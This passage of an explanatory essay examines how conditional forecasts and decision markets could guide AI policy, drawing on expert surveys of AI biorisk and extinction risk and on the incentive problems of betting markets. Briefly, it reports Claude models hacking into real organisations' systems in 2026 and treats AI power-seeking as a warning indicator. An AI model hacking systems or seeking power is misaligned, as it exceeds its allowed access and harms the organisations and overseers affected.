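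Conditioning on the wrong factor can also introduce an error. Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, warns against conditioning on anything that the policy itself changes. For example, if licensing works by making laboratories test their models more thoroughly, a question that holds the amount of testing fixed will hide most of the benefit of licensing. The question therefore has to specify the danger at the time of the decision, in terms that somebody can check. "The models are highly dangerous" is too vague, but "an outside evaluator has found that the model can break into a defended company network" might be specific enough.

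A simpler approach is to ask directly about an imposed policy. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, note that a forecaster who is convinced mask mandates save lives may still predict more Covid deaths if the government adopts a mandate, because governments adopt mandates when deaths are high. They therefore ask what would happen if the government implemented the policy immediately, with everything else the same at first, so forecasters don't have to imagine which crisis led to it. If the policy were instead imposed in a year's time, forecasters would also have to guess what the world will look like by then.

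Karger and colleagues measure a policy's effect against a baseline forecast, which may already include some chance that the government adopts the policy. In the licensing example, the baseline is about 10.5%, so licensing would seem to cut the risk by less than 3 points, although its full effect is 7.75 points. They mention the solution, which is to also ask what would happen if the government did not adopt the policy. A harder problem is that a real government never adopts a policy with everything else unchanged. If a licensing law appeared without a majority behind it, there might be too few inspectors to enforce it.

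Good timing removes part of the bias. If the question is about a law passed next month and harm over the following two years, that harm can't be the reason for the law. A hidden cause, such as secret test results, can still affect both. Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed decision markets, blames the bias on information that arrives between the forecast and the decision. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he suggests forecasting just before the decision and letting people with inside information take part. In the licensing example, forecasters who had seen the government's evidence would give either 20% and 40% or 2.5% and 5%, depending on what it showed. But a government may not want to share that evidence, and a forecast made just before a vote comes too late to help anyone draft the law.

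Researchers can also compare places that differ in little except the policy. Suppose a licensing bill passes by one vote in one American state and fails by one vote in a similar state. Chance then largely determines which state has the law, so a forecast of the difference between the two states is close to a forecast of the law's effect. Dynomight describes a related proposal by Hanson, in which bets on a president's effect on war would count only if the election was nearly tied. However, narrow results can have consequences of their own, such as riots by the losing side. The comparison is also harder for AI. A laboratory that makes its model safer to get a licence in one state will probably sell the same model in the other, so the comparison would show little difference even if the law worked well.

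Randomising is the most reliable solution, because a random choice has no hidden connection to the danger. Not every decision has to be random. In a scheme that Dynomight describes, the official rolls a 20-sided die. On any number from 1 to 19, the bets are cancelled and the official decides freely, using the forecasts as a guide. On a 20, the bets count and a coin toss decides. Because the bets count only when the coin decides, forecasters' best answers in the licensing example are 7.75% and 15.5%. However, one time in 40 the official has to do the opposite of what seems best. A regulator might accept that when choosing which laboratories to inspect, but is unlikely to when deciding whether to ban a dangerous kind of model.

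Choosing at random some of the time doesn't remove the incentive to misreport if forecasts are also scored when the official decides freely. In the example where the forecaster reports 40% for both safety programmes, Boeken and his co-authors let the regulator choose at random a third of the time. Lying still gives a better expected score, about 0.22 against 0.24 for honesty (lower is better). One solution is to divide each score by the probability of the choice that led to it, so that rare choices count for more. The organisers then need to know those probabilities, which are easy to work out for a die roll but hard to estimate for a parliament's decision.

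### The branch that never happens

A pair of conditional forecasts can never be fully checked against events. If a government passes a licensing law, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition comes true, so if a forecaster says 10% with the law and 40% without it, Metaculus scores the 10% but not the 30-point difference, which is the law's predicted effect.

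Forecasters also have little reason to work on a branch that probably won't happen. Suppose a law has a 5% chance of passing. A 30-point error in the forecast for the branch where it passes adds 0.09 to the expected Brier score if the law passes, but only 0.0045 on average. A 10-point error in the branch where it fails adds about twice as much on average. A forecaster with limited time therefore has more reason to spend it on the branch without the law, although a legislator considering proposing the law needs both forecasts equally. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a similar problem with bets on scientific studies when researchers can repeat only a few of them. Its remedy is to choose the studies at random, for example with a 5% chance each, and multiply the payoffs on the chosen ones by 20.

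Where organisers can't randomise, they can score forecasters against one another. Karger and colleagues split skilled forecasters into two teams and pay each person for coming close to the other team's median forecast. They designed this as a Keynesian beauty contest. They expect forecasters to work honestly if everyone knows that the others have good records and will try hard, because each person's best guess at a careful forecaster's answer is then their own careful answer.

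In June 2021, they tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known, such as oil prices and Covid cases a few weeks ahead. They recruited 1,284 people online, scoring some against a panel of experts and others against the real outcomes. The first group was about as accurate as the second, though slightly worse on a second measure. Both groups beat people who had no reward for accuracy.

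They had already used the method in August 2020, when they asked two teams of about a dozen top forecasters how 13 policies would affect American Covid deaths. The teams did not communicate, but their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is good evidence that the method is consistent, but weaker evidence that it is accurate, because both teams could draw on the same published models. Their combined baseline forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the actual number was almost 379,000. Seven of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their true beliefs, though usually not by much.

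The method is least suited to questions that depend on secret information, because a forecaster who knows something that the other team doesn't has a reason to leave it out. Karger and colleagues reply that in a team of 50, somebody will probably find the same information. If each member has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the whole team misses it only about 0.5% of the time. Their argument may hold for an obscure article, but not for a failed safety test that only a laboratory's own staff know about.

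In a simulation, researchers can observe what happens both with and without a change. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests AI forecasters on Freeciv, a computer strategy game about rival civilisations. The researchers copy a saved game, change one thing, such as adding 500 gold to a treasury, and let the changed game play on, so they can check the forecast for each version against its own outcome. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, similarly had hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations in its FOCUS programme. Such tests can identify people or models that reason well about cause and effect. But the computer players in Freeciv follow fixed rules, and Lee and colleagues warn that skill at the game may not carry over to opponents who adapt as people do.

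A more realistic test is to forecast the results of real trials. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had language models predict the results of economic studies from plans the researchers had registered in advance. The models' errors were small on 1,459 questions from 36 papers. This shows that forecasters can predict causal effects, at least for the kinds of policy economists can study this way. Nobody can run such a trial of a national AI law, so a good record on economic studies would be only indirect evidence about forecasts of that law's effects.

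Even a forecast that scores well can be about the wrong policy, because "a licensing law passes" covers many different laws. One might require independent testing before every release, while another might require only a form. Suppose strict licensing would cut the risk of harm from 15.5% to 5%, weak licensing would cut it to 15%, and 80% of the laws that could pass are weak. The forecast risk for imposing "a licensing law" is then 13%, far above the 5% a legislator could achieve with a strict bill.

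Karger and colleagues had this difficulty even with a fairly precise definition. Their forecasters ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the most effective single policy, but several later studies found only weak evidence that such orders worked. Karger and colleagues suggest that the findings differ partly because the order in their study was much stricter than many of those American officials issued.

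For AI laws, the question should also state when the law's duties take effect. A forecast of harm in 2026 "if the EU passes the AI Act" would have counted the law as passed, even though its duties for high-risk systems had been postponed and did not yet apply that year.

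## What have conditional forecasts found about AI risk?

In two of the main studies, experts thought a disaster would be about five times as likely if AI gained certain abilities or advanced rapidly. In the one on biological risk, they also expected two safeguards to remove most of the increase. Most of these figures already account for what the experts expected governments and laboratories to do, so they are a better guide to what would worry experts than to what a policy would achieve.

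### Biological risk and two safeguards

Most of this work comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock. Its study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts. Participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then how that chance would change in 13 scenarios, each describing something that language models had proved able to do by early 2026.

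In one scenario, a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the results:

| Assumption | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team on the virology test | 1.5% |
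| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards in place | 0.4% |

The median expert was slightly more worried by a high test score than by a scenario in which half of non-experts could make a live virus. That ordering is odd, and it is a reason not to take differences of a quarter of a point seriously.

Under the first safeguard, AI companies would keep their models' weights private, so that users could not remove the protections, and would block "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's rules. Under the second, major economies would legally require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. The 0.4% forecast assumes both safeguards, so it doesn't show which would reduce the risk more. The drop from 1.25% to 0.4% would undo about nine tenths of the increase over the baseline.

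This comparison is more useful to a minister than most conditional forecasts because it holds AI's capabilities fixed while varying the safeguards. Otherwise, a government's decision to make screening compulsory would be evidence that AI had become dangerous, as licensing was in the earlier example. The two safeguards would cut the risk by 0.85 percentage points a year, saving at least 850 lives a year on average, since each epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people. But this estimate assumes that half of non-experts can already make influenza with AI's help, and it relies on the experts' judgement because nobody had tested the safeguards against real attackers.

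Most respondents expected no model to match the virologists until after 2030. The researchers then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, to compare OpenAI's o3 model with teams of virologists, and found that o3 had matched the best team by April 2025. Models had probably also reached another of the abilities, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats.

Now that a model has passed the test, the experts would not necessarily put the risk at 1.5%, the figure they gave for that case. They gave it when they thought a pass was unlikely. Anyone who puts the risk at 0.3% overall, and at 1.5% if a model passes, can think a pass at most 20% likely, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. To imagine a pass so soon, the experts may have assumed much faster AI progress in general, which would account for part of the extra risk. When a model did pass, they could instead have concluded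 that the test was easier than they had thought.

A later survey suggests that forecasters did not end up at 1.5%. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for the same kind of forecast some months after o3 had matched the virologists. The median was again 0.3%, even though the question now also covered outbreaks that killed fewer people but did $1 trillion of damage. The two groups were not the same people, so this doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. Some may also have expected safeguards to offset the new ability, since Anthropic had applied its stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 that May.

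### What novices managed in a laboratory

The later survey accompanied a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI can do in biology. In the trial, 153 novices had eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus by inserting DNA into cells. They received the necessary materials and very little instruction. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use language models from the summer of 2025, some without their biological safeguards.

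| Share of novices completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast overall | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work and made the worst forecasts, although there were only 17 of them. They may have forgotten how hard the tasks are for a beginner.

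About five people succeeded in one group and four in the other. These results rule out the large benefit most forecasters expected, but not a small one. If language models had raised the success rate to 10%, a group of that size would still have produced four or fewer successes about one time in ten. The trial also did not test models released since then.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the result, saw one another's forecasts and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They cut their forecasts of novices' ability to make a virus by much more, presumably because causing an epidemic takes more than that ability. Their risk estimates also moved closer together, but seeing one another's forecasts could have caused this as easily as learning the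 trial's result.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how the results of future trials would change their estimates of the outbreak risk. If a repeat in 2026 found that 25% of novices succeeded with language models and 5% without, the median forecaster would put the risk at 0.7%. If half of novices succeeded, the median estimate would be 1.3%. A health ministry could use answers like these to decide in advance which precautions each trial result would justify. The forecasters expected little change, predicting that 7% of the language-model group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. A ministry should not count on progress being that slow, given how badly the earlier group misjudged the virology test.

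Forecasters had underestimated how well models would do on a written virology test and overestimated how much they would help novices in a laboratory. A government whose response rule depended on the test would have acted in the spring of 2025, while one that waited for novices to succeed would have had no reason to act on this trial. The trial is closer to the real danger, but it takes months, and AI companies have released newer models by the time the results are out. The test gives an earlier warning but more false alarms.

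### Chains of warning signs

In the two biological studies, researchers chose the indicators. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) instead asked experts which indicators would change their minds. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The final question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

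Each interviewee gave a probability for that, then named an event that was at least 10% likely to happen by about 2030 and would raise that probability a lot. Assuming that event had happened, they named another for about 2050, and then a third for about 2070. In one person's chain, the first event was AI systems locking many people out of some important part of their lives. The second was AI systems killing people on a large scale while governments responded poorly, and the third was nobody having built an *aligned* artificial general intelligence, meaning one that reliably does what people intend. The researchers turned the interviews into 75 questions and offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the best.

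They ranked questions by *value of information*, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to reduce their uncertainty about the final question. They measured uncertainty by *entropy*:

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Entropy is 1 for a 50% chance and zero for a certainty. One superforecaster's answers about the lockout event show how the calculation works. This person thought extinction 0.1% likely and the lockout 0.5% likely, but put extinction at 10% if the lockout happened. In 200,000 imaginary futures, that gives:

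| | Futures | Extinctions | Chance of extinction | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before knowing the answer | 200,000 | 200 | 0.1% | 0.0114 |
| The lockout happens | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0.469 |
| It does not happen | 199,000 | 100 | 0.05% | 0.0062 |

The expected entropy after learning the answer is 0.005 × 0.469 + 0.995 × 0.0062, or about 0.0085. That is 25% less than the initial 0.0114, so the question scores 25% of the maximum. The score is this high because half the probability of extinction lies in the 0.5% of futures where the lockout happens.

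Eight superforecasters and 11 experts rated the best questions, though each expert saw only some of them. On average the experts thought extinction 17% likely and the superforecasters 0.25%. These are the average scores of the leading indicators, as a share of the maximum:

| Indicator | Superforecasters | Experts | Response in the wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people and the global response is ineffective | 6.34% | Not asked | Yes |
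| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 3.55% | 1.26% | No |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% | No |
| By 2050, developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 1.59% | 3.00% | Yes |
| By 2030, experts think pathogens that could cause extinction are feasible and cheap | 1.37% | 0.18% | No |
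| By 2070, AI spending is high, alignment looks hard and Congress pays little attention to safety | 0.54% | 10.19% | Yes |
| By 2070, no aligned artificial general intelligence exists | 0.37% | 14.71% | No |

The superforecasters' top indicator is a poor early warning, since a million people would already be dead. It also combines the disaster with the world's response, because the answer is yes only if an expert panel finds that the response cut the chance of a similar disaster in the next three years by less than 10%. A "no" could therefore mean that AI killed nobody or that governments responded well after it killed a million people.

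The question about power-seeking has a similar problem. Its list of power-seeking behaviour includes hacking, and Claude models hacked into real organisations' systems in 2026. But a "yes" also requires the developer to try to disable or destroy the system, voluntarily or because a regulator orders it. Anthropic stopped some tests and paused some training, which probably falls short of that. If developers ignored such behaviour completely, the answer would stay "no", yet the experts said they would be least worried if the answer was still "no" in 2050.

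The question about Congress measures the response by how often members mention AI safety. Attention counts as low unless, in at least one year, they mention it about as often as they mentioned Covid in 2021. Legislators could therefore avoid a "low attention" result by talking about AI safety more, without passing any laws.

The interviewee's original version of the lockout question required an inadequate response, such as "security theater". The question writers dropped that condition, which made the answer easier to check but left forecasters to guess how governments would react. The experts thought extinction was 1.9 times as likely if the lockout happened. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why, since a frightening event might reduce the risk by making governments take AI more seriously.

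The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that these experts might not expect this kind of event to provoke a useful reaction. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a related project with many of the same people, had found the opposite. That project brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI, including a worried group that thought an existential catastrophe 20% likely by 2100. The worried group said that AI incidents that killed many people or did great damage would lower their estimate, mostly because people would react. Forecasters can therefore raise or lower their risk estimates in response to the same type of event, depending on how they expect people to react.

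McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links in a tree to be causal, and officials should not read them that way. For example, the superforecasters thought extinction about 20% less likely if no aligned general intelligence existed by 2070. One possible reason is that this condition includes worlds where nobody has built a general intelligence at all. The superforecasters probably did not think that failing to align AI would make people safer.

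The ranking is fragile. The single forecaster in the worked example accounts for most of the lockout question's 3.55%, and the other seven average only about 0.5%. That forecaster's answers gave the question a score of 25%, but their answers in a quick first round two months earlier had given it 1.8%. Across all the questions about 2030, the superforecasters' first-round scores were almost uncorrelated with their later ones. None of the differences between individual indicators was statistically significant.

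The evidence is somewhat better for the method than for any particular indicator. Among questions about 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting sites, a statistically significant difference. But only seven or eight people rated the questions, and all of them were sceptical about extinction. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public version, lets anyone forecast four of the indicators and how each would change the chance of extinction, which could eventually provide a larger sample.

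### Slow and rapid progress

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel questions the same people repeatedly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that this may help to separate real changes of mind from noise, which is hard to do with one-off surveys like the one behind the trees. The panel's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, compared two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

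The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's forecasts. A catastrophe here means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

| Forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
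| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| The same in 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| The same in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The forecast risk for 2100 is five times as high with rapid progress. The median expert also attributed about two thirds of all global catastrophe risk to AI with rapid progress, compared with roughly 30% with slow progress.

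The scenario behind the 10% forecast fixes how capable AI becomes but leaves each expert to judge how governments would respond, so the forecast doesn't assume that current policies continue. In their written reasons, some experts expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress was more dangerous because it left policymakers and society less time to adapt. The gap between 2% and 10% therefore partly reflects how well the experts expected governments to cope with each pace of change.

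In principle, forecasts could show a higher risk from rapid AI progress only because governments would be less likely to act in time. Suppose that AI has an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe without new safeguards and a 1% chance with them, however fast it advances. If governments are 90% likely to act in time when progress is slow, the overall risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11%, or 2%. If they are only 10% likely to act in time when progress is rapid, the overall risk is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 11%, or 10%. The published forecasts are also consistent with rapid progress making the technology itself five times as dangerous. A minister who believed that might prefer to slow AI down, while one who believed the first explanation would prepare emergency rules in advance.

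Forecasters could separate the two by re-estimating the 10% figure twice, once assuming no new rules and once assuming specified safeguards. The ninth wave included a question about when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model, which could serve as one such condition. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, came closer to this comparison by asking about both business as usual and "pragmatic mitigations". Under business as usual, the experts saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years from each of 18 kinds of AI risk. Some stayed above 10% even with the mitigations.

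But MIT's bar for a catastrophe was much lower, at a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm. The ninth wave includes a question with the same financial threshold, on whether an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, and a 25% chance of happening by 2031 if it happened at all, which implies roughly 16% by 2031. That is surprisingly low given that MIT's survey put 18 separate risks above 10%, even if many of those overlap. MIT's business-as-usual assumption and its inclusion of intangible harms could explain part of the gap, but a minister who saw only one survey would get a very different impression of the problem's urgency from a minister who saw only the other.

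The cybercrime forecasts are easier to check, because the FBI publishes a figure every year. The experts' forecasts for 2026 already differ by $6 billion between the two scenarios, even though the year was almost half over when they answered. AI's abilities in 2030 can't affect losses in 2026, but rapid progress by 2030 would suggest that AI is already advancing quickly.

Reported losses doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, growing about 27% a year. At that rate they would reach about $87 billion in 2031, well above the median expert's forecast of $70 billion even with rapid progress. The experts may have expected better defences or new rules, or they may have been wary of extending a steep trend. Still, they saw a one-in-four chance of losses reaching $93 billion or more with rapid progress.

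The FBI's figure also covers only a small part of the harm. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* puts the worldwide cost, including spending on defence, at about $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. If the United States made companies report more of their losses, the FBI's figure could pass $70 billion even without rapid AI progress or more crime.

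## Could decision markets guide AI policy?

Decision markets might help an agency with small safety decisions it makes many times a year, but they are badly suited to choosing a national AI law. Traders have a reason to be honest only if the agency sometimes picks an option at random and the bets pay out within a few years, and few laws meet either condition.

### How the bets would work

A *decision market* is a set of betting markets, one for each option, whose prices help someone choose between the options. It produces conditional forecasts like those in the expert surveys, but from people with money at stake. Robin Hanson first posted the idea online in April 1996, as he recalls in *My Best Idea* (2026), and published a fuller account in 1999.

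Suppose a government is deciding whether to make AI companies submit new models to outside testing. A decision market could work like this:

1. On 1 March, the organisers open a market in a contract that pays $1 if an AI system does at least $1 billion of damage by the end of 2029. Trades in this market count only if the government adopts the rule.
2. They open a second market in the same contract, where trades count only if the government rejects the rule.
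3. On 1 April, the contract costs 12 cents in the first market and 20 cents in the second. The traders' combined estimate is therefore a 12% chance of such damage with the rule and 20% without it, and the government adopts the rule.
4. The organisers refund all trades in the second market. Trades in the first market stand, and the contracts pay out if the damage occurs.

In *Policy Markets*, Hanson (1996) built the refund into the bets themselves, using the example of a presidential election and the risk of war. In the AI case, a trader would swap $1 for two vouchers, one worth $1 if the government adopts the rule and one worth $1 if the government rejects it. She would spend only adoption vouchers in the first market. If the government rejected the rule, everything she held in that market would become worthless, but her rejection voucher would pay back her $1.

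Hanson later proposed a system of government on this basis, called *futarchy*. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, and a proposed policy becomes law when market prices clearly imply that it would raise that measure. For AI, the representatives would have to agree in advance, for example, how many lost jobs are worth a faster cure for a disease. The government in the example uses the prices only as advice, which is a much smaller change.

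In 1996, people used the Iowa Electronic Markets to bet on each party's share of the presidential vote, conditional on whom the Republicans nominated. *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems* (Berg and Rietz, 2003) uses these prices to show how a party could get advice before choosing its candidate.

### The Policy Analysis Market

The US government came close to trying conditional markets on foreign policy. In 2001, DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, began funding research on prediction markets, including the Policy Analysis Market. Hanson, who helped design it, describes the plan in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*. Traders would forecast military activity, political instability, economic growth and American involvement in eight Middle Eastern nations, quarter by quarter. They could also bet on combinations, such as how moving US troops out of Saudi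 Arabia would affect stability there.

Combinations multiply the number of prices, and a market with few traders can't keep them all accurate. In an early simulation, a dozen students trading for real money made only about a dozen trades over a few days. The team then turned to an automated market maker, software that always offers to buy or sell. In laboratory tests where six traders had five minutes to set 255 prices, this software gave the most accurate results. But it loses money on average, and the team had budgeted only $50,000 for its losses, so they limited each bet to a few tens of dollars. That limit would have prevented anyone from making a fortune by betting on a coup, but it would also have given people with valuable secrets little reason to trade.

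On 28 July 2003, Senator Ron Wyden and another senator held a press conference to condemn the project. *Wyden Wins in Fight Against Government Waste* (2003), a press release from Wyden's office, said bidders would have profited from assassinations, coups and missile attacks. Hanson denies that the team planned to take bets on individual terrorist attacks, but the project's website did show the assassination of Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack as sample items. The Defense Department cancelled the project the morning after the press conference, about a month before 100 testers were due to start trading with $100 each.

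DARPA's director gave another reason for stopping in *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003), asking whether people would keep trading once the authorities used the market to prevent attacks. Bond and Goldstein found that traders gain little from discovering a danger that officials then remove. Conditional contracts only partly solve this problem, because a trader who bets on an attack "if the police do nothing" gets a refund if the police act but earns nothing for the warning.

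### Why refunds reward lying

Refunds also let traders move an option's price without risk if they expect the government to reject it. In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed that traders can profit from this when the decision-maker always picks the best-looking option. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the problem with a company choosing between solar and wind power.

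In an AI version of the example with the same probabilities, a regulator must choose between licensing and audits, and the market prices estimate each option's chance of a year without a serious incident. The price is 67% for licensing and 40% for audits. The last trader before the market closes discovers that licensing has only a 33% chance. The organisers pay her $900 times any improvement she makes to the Brier score of the chosen option's price. Correcting the licensing price improves its expected score by about 0.11, so the correction earns her about $100 on average if the regulator chooses licensing.

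| What the trader does | Final price of licensing | Final price of audits | Expected pay if the regulator always picks the higher price | Expected pay if it does so 95% of the time, with scaled payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | 33% | 40% | $0 | $100 |
| Exaggerates licensing's chance | 41% | 40% | $95 | $95 |
| Understates the chance for audits | 33% | 30% | $100 | $91 |

Suppose a trader discovers that licensing gives a 33% chance of a safe year, lower than its market price and lower than the 40% chance under audits. If she lowers the licensing price to 33%, the regulator switches to audits and she earns nothing for her discovery. She does better by stopping at 41%, just high enough for licensing to win. Her best choice is to lower licensing to 33% and push audits down to 30%, which costs her nothing because the organisers cancel trades on the policy that isn't chosen.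 Either way, the regulator chooses licensing and has a 33% chance of a safe year instead of 40%.

The last column shows how Chen, Kash and colleagues apply the remedy of random choices and scaled scores to a market in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*. The regulator follows the prices 95% of the time and takes the less favoured option 5% of the time. The organisers multiply payments and losses by 20 (1 ÷ 0.05) when the regulator takes the less favoured option, and by about 1.05 (1 ÷ 0.95) when it takes the favourite. The expected reward for correcting a price is then the same whichever option the regulator is likely to choose, so traders can expect to earn the most by being honest.

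Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can strictly reward honesty if, and only if, every option has some chance of being chosen. If the regulator will never choose audits, a trader's forecast about audits can't be checked against an outcome, so her payment can't depend on whether it was honest. The proof covers only traders who consider one trade at a time, so someone who trades repeatedly might still profit by bluffing early and then correcting the people she misled.

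The less often a decision-maker chooses at random, the more money is at stake. In the example, an honest trader whose correction counts only because of the 5% chance that the regulator deviates from the prices wins $6,000 if there is an incident and owes $6,000 if there isn't. If the regulator deviated only once in 1,000 decisions, the trader would win or owe $300,000. The decision-maker's worst possible loss grows without limit as the chance of choosing an option approaches zero. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that decision-makers favour the best-looking option as heavily as their budget for the worst case allows.

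*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) describes a way to make the payments easier to manage. Traders pay for contracts upfront and get no refund if the regulator chooses another option. A contract on an option with a 5% chance of being chosen pays $20 if the regulator picks that option and the predicted outcome happens. Traders can't lose more than they paid, but the organisers still have to cover the occasional large payout. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) proposes insurance to move this risk to a third party.

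Lying may be less common in practice than the theory suggests. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) reports an online experiment in which traders received accurate information about two urns, each with either 32 or 68 black balls out of 100. The experimenters then drew a ball from one urn, hoping for a black one. Traders who were alone in the market manipulated prices when the urn with the higher price was always chosen. The manipulation disappeared when there was a second trader, presumably because neither could count on making the last trade. Choosing the urn partly at random didn't reduce lying and led to more wrong decisions.

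This is some reason to prefer a simple rule in a busy market. But participants earned only about $2.50 each. Teschner and colleagues also excluded people who cared which urn won, whereas an AI company would care a great deal which rule won.

A government could avoid random choices by asking one expert for a recommendation and paying for a good outcome, much as in the example of the two safety programmes. Chen and colleagues prove that such payments can work for many kinds of preferences, including a preference for the best result on average. But a single expert may know less than a group of traders. The method also assumes that the expert has no stake in the choice, so it would not suit experts who work for AI companies.

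### Why coin B cost 90 cents

Decision market prices can be misleading even when everyone is honest. The blogger Dynomight showed this with a thought experiment about two coins, which Bolton Bailey, a user of the betting site Manifold, turned into a real market in 2025. Coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. A day before trading ends, everyone learns which kind B is. The organiser then flips the coin with the higher price, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and cancels bets on the other coin.

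A is slightly more likely to land heads, but B rose to about 90%, or 90 cents for a $1 contract, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from the site's newsletter. The break-even price explains why. Suppose a trader buys B for *U* dollars before the announcement. If B always lands heads, its price rises, the organiser flips it and she receives $1. If it always lands tails, its price falls, the organiser flips A and she gets *U* back. She breaks even when

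*U* = 0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × *U*

The solution is *U* = 1, so any price below $1 is a bargain. The buyer makes a profit if B is good and gets her money back if it is bad.

The real price was lower, perhaps because traders weren't sure that everything would go to plan. Hanson allows for this with a chance *a* that the higher price ends up on the wrong coin. The break-even price is then the chance that B lands heads, given that the organiser flips it:

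*U* = 0.59(1 − *a*) ÷ [0.59(1 − *a*) + 0.41*a*]

A price of 90 cents corresponds to an error rate of about 14%. At an error rate of 50%, the choice of coin gives no information about B, and the price falls to an unbiased 59 cents.

Still, the market would have led to a good decision. By the time trading ended, everyone knew what B was, and the better coin had the higher price. Someone who waited for the announcement had an 84% chance of heads, compared with 60% for someone who acted on the early price and chose A.

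Dynomight therefore proposed a harder version in which the market can close without warning. Each day, there is a 1-in-30 chance that it closes and an equal chance that everyone learns what B is. Suppose B now has a 45% chance of being the always-heads coin. In 100 such markets, about 50 close before the announcement, and B lands heads in 22.5 of them. In the other 50, the announcement comes first, and bets on B stand only if it is the always-heads coin, which happens 22.5 times. So bets on B stand in 72.5 markets and win in 45, which makes the contract worth 62 cents. That is more than the 60 cents for A, so whenever the market closes early, the organiser flips a coin with a 45% chance of heads instead of one with 60%.

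Dynomight concludes that no change to the payouts can make these prices show what a choice would cause. Suppose two traders agree about what happens when the market approves an option, but disagree about what would happen if the government adopted it after the market rejected it. Their bets have the same payouts, so they will pay the same price despite their disagreement. Dynomight assumes that organisers always cancel bets on the rejected option. The argument is close to Chen and colleagues' theorem. Making occasional choices at random avoids both problems. Dynomight wants more conditional markets, but thinks people should treat them as cautiously as any other correlation.

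### Price, information, decision

Hanson agrees that both coin prices are badly biased. He replies that the bias arises only if traders set a price, new information then arrives, and someone then uses that information to decide. He therefore advises holding the market just before an announced decision and letting insiders trade. *Decision Selection Bias* shows that the bias can make market prices favor keeping a chief executive whom the board should dismiss. Hanson built that example as a worst case and found the problem rare across the other cases he tried.

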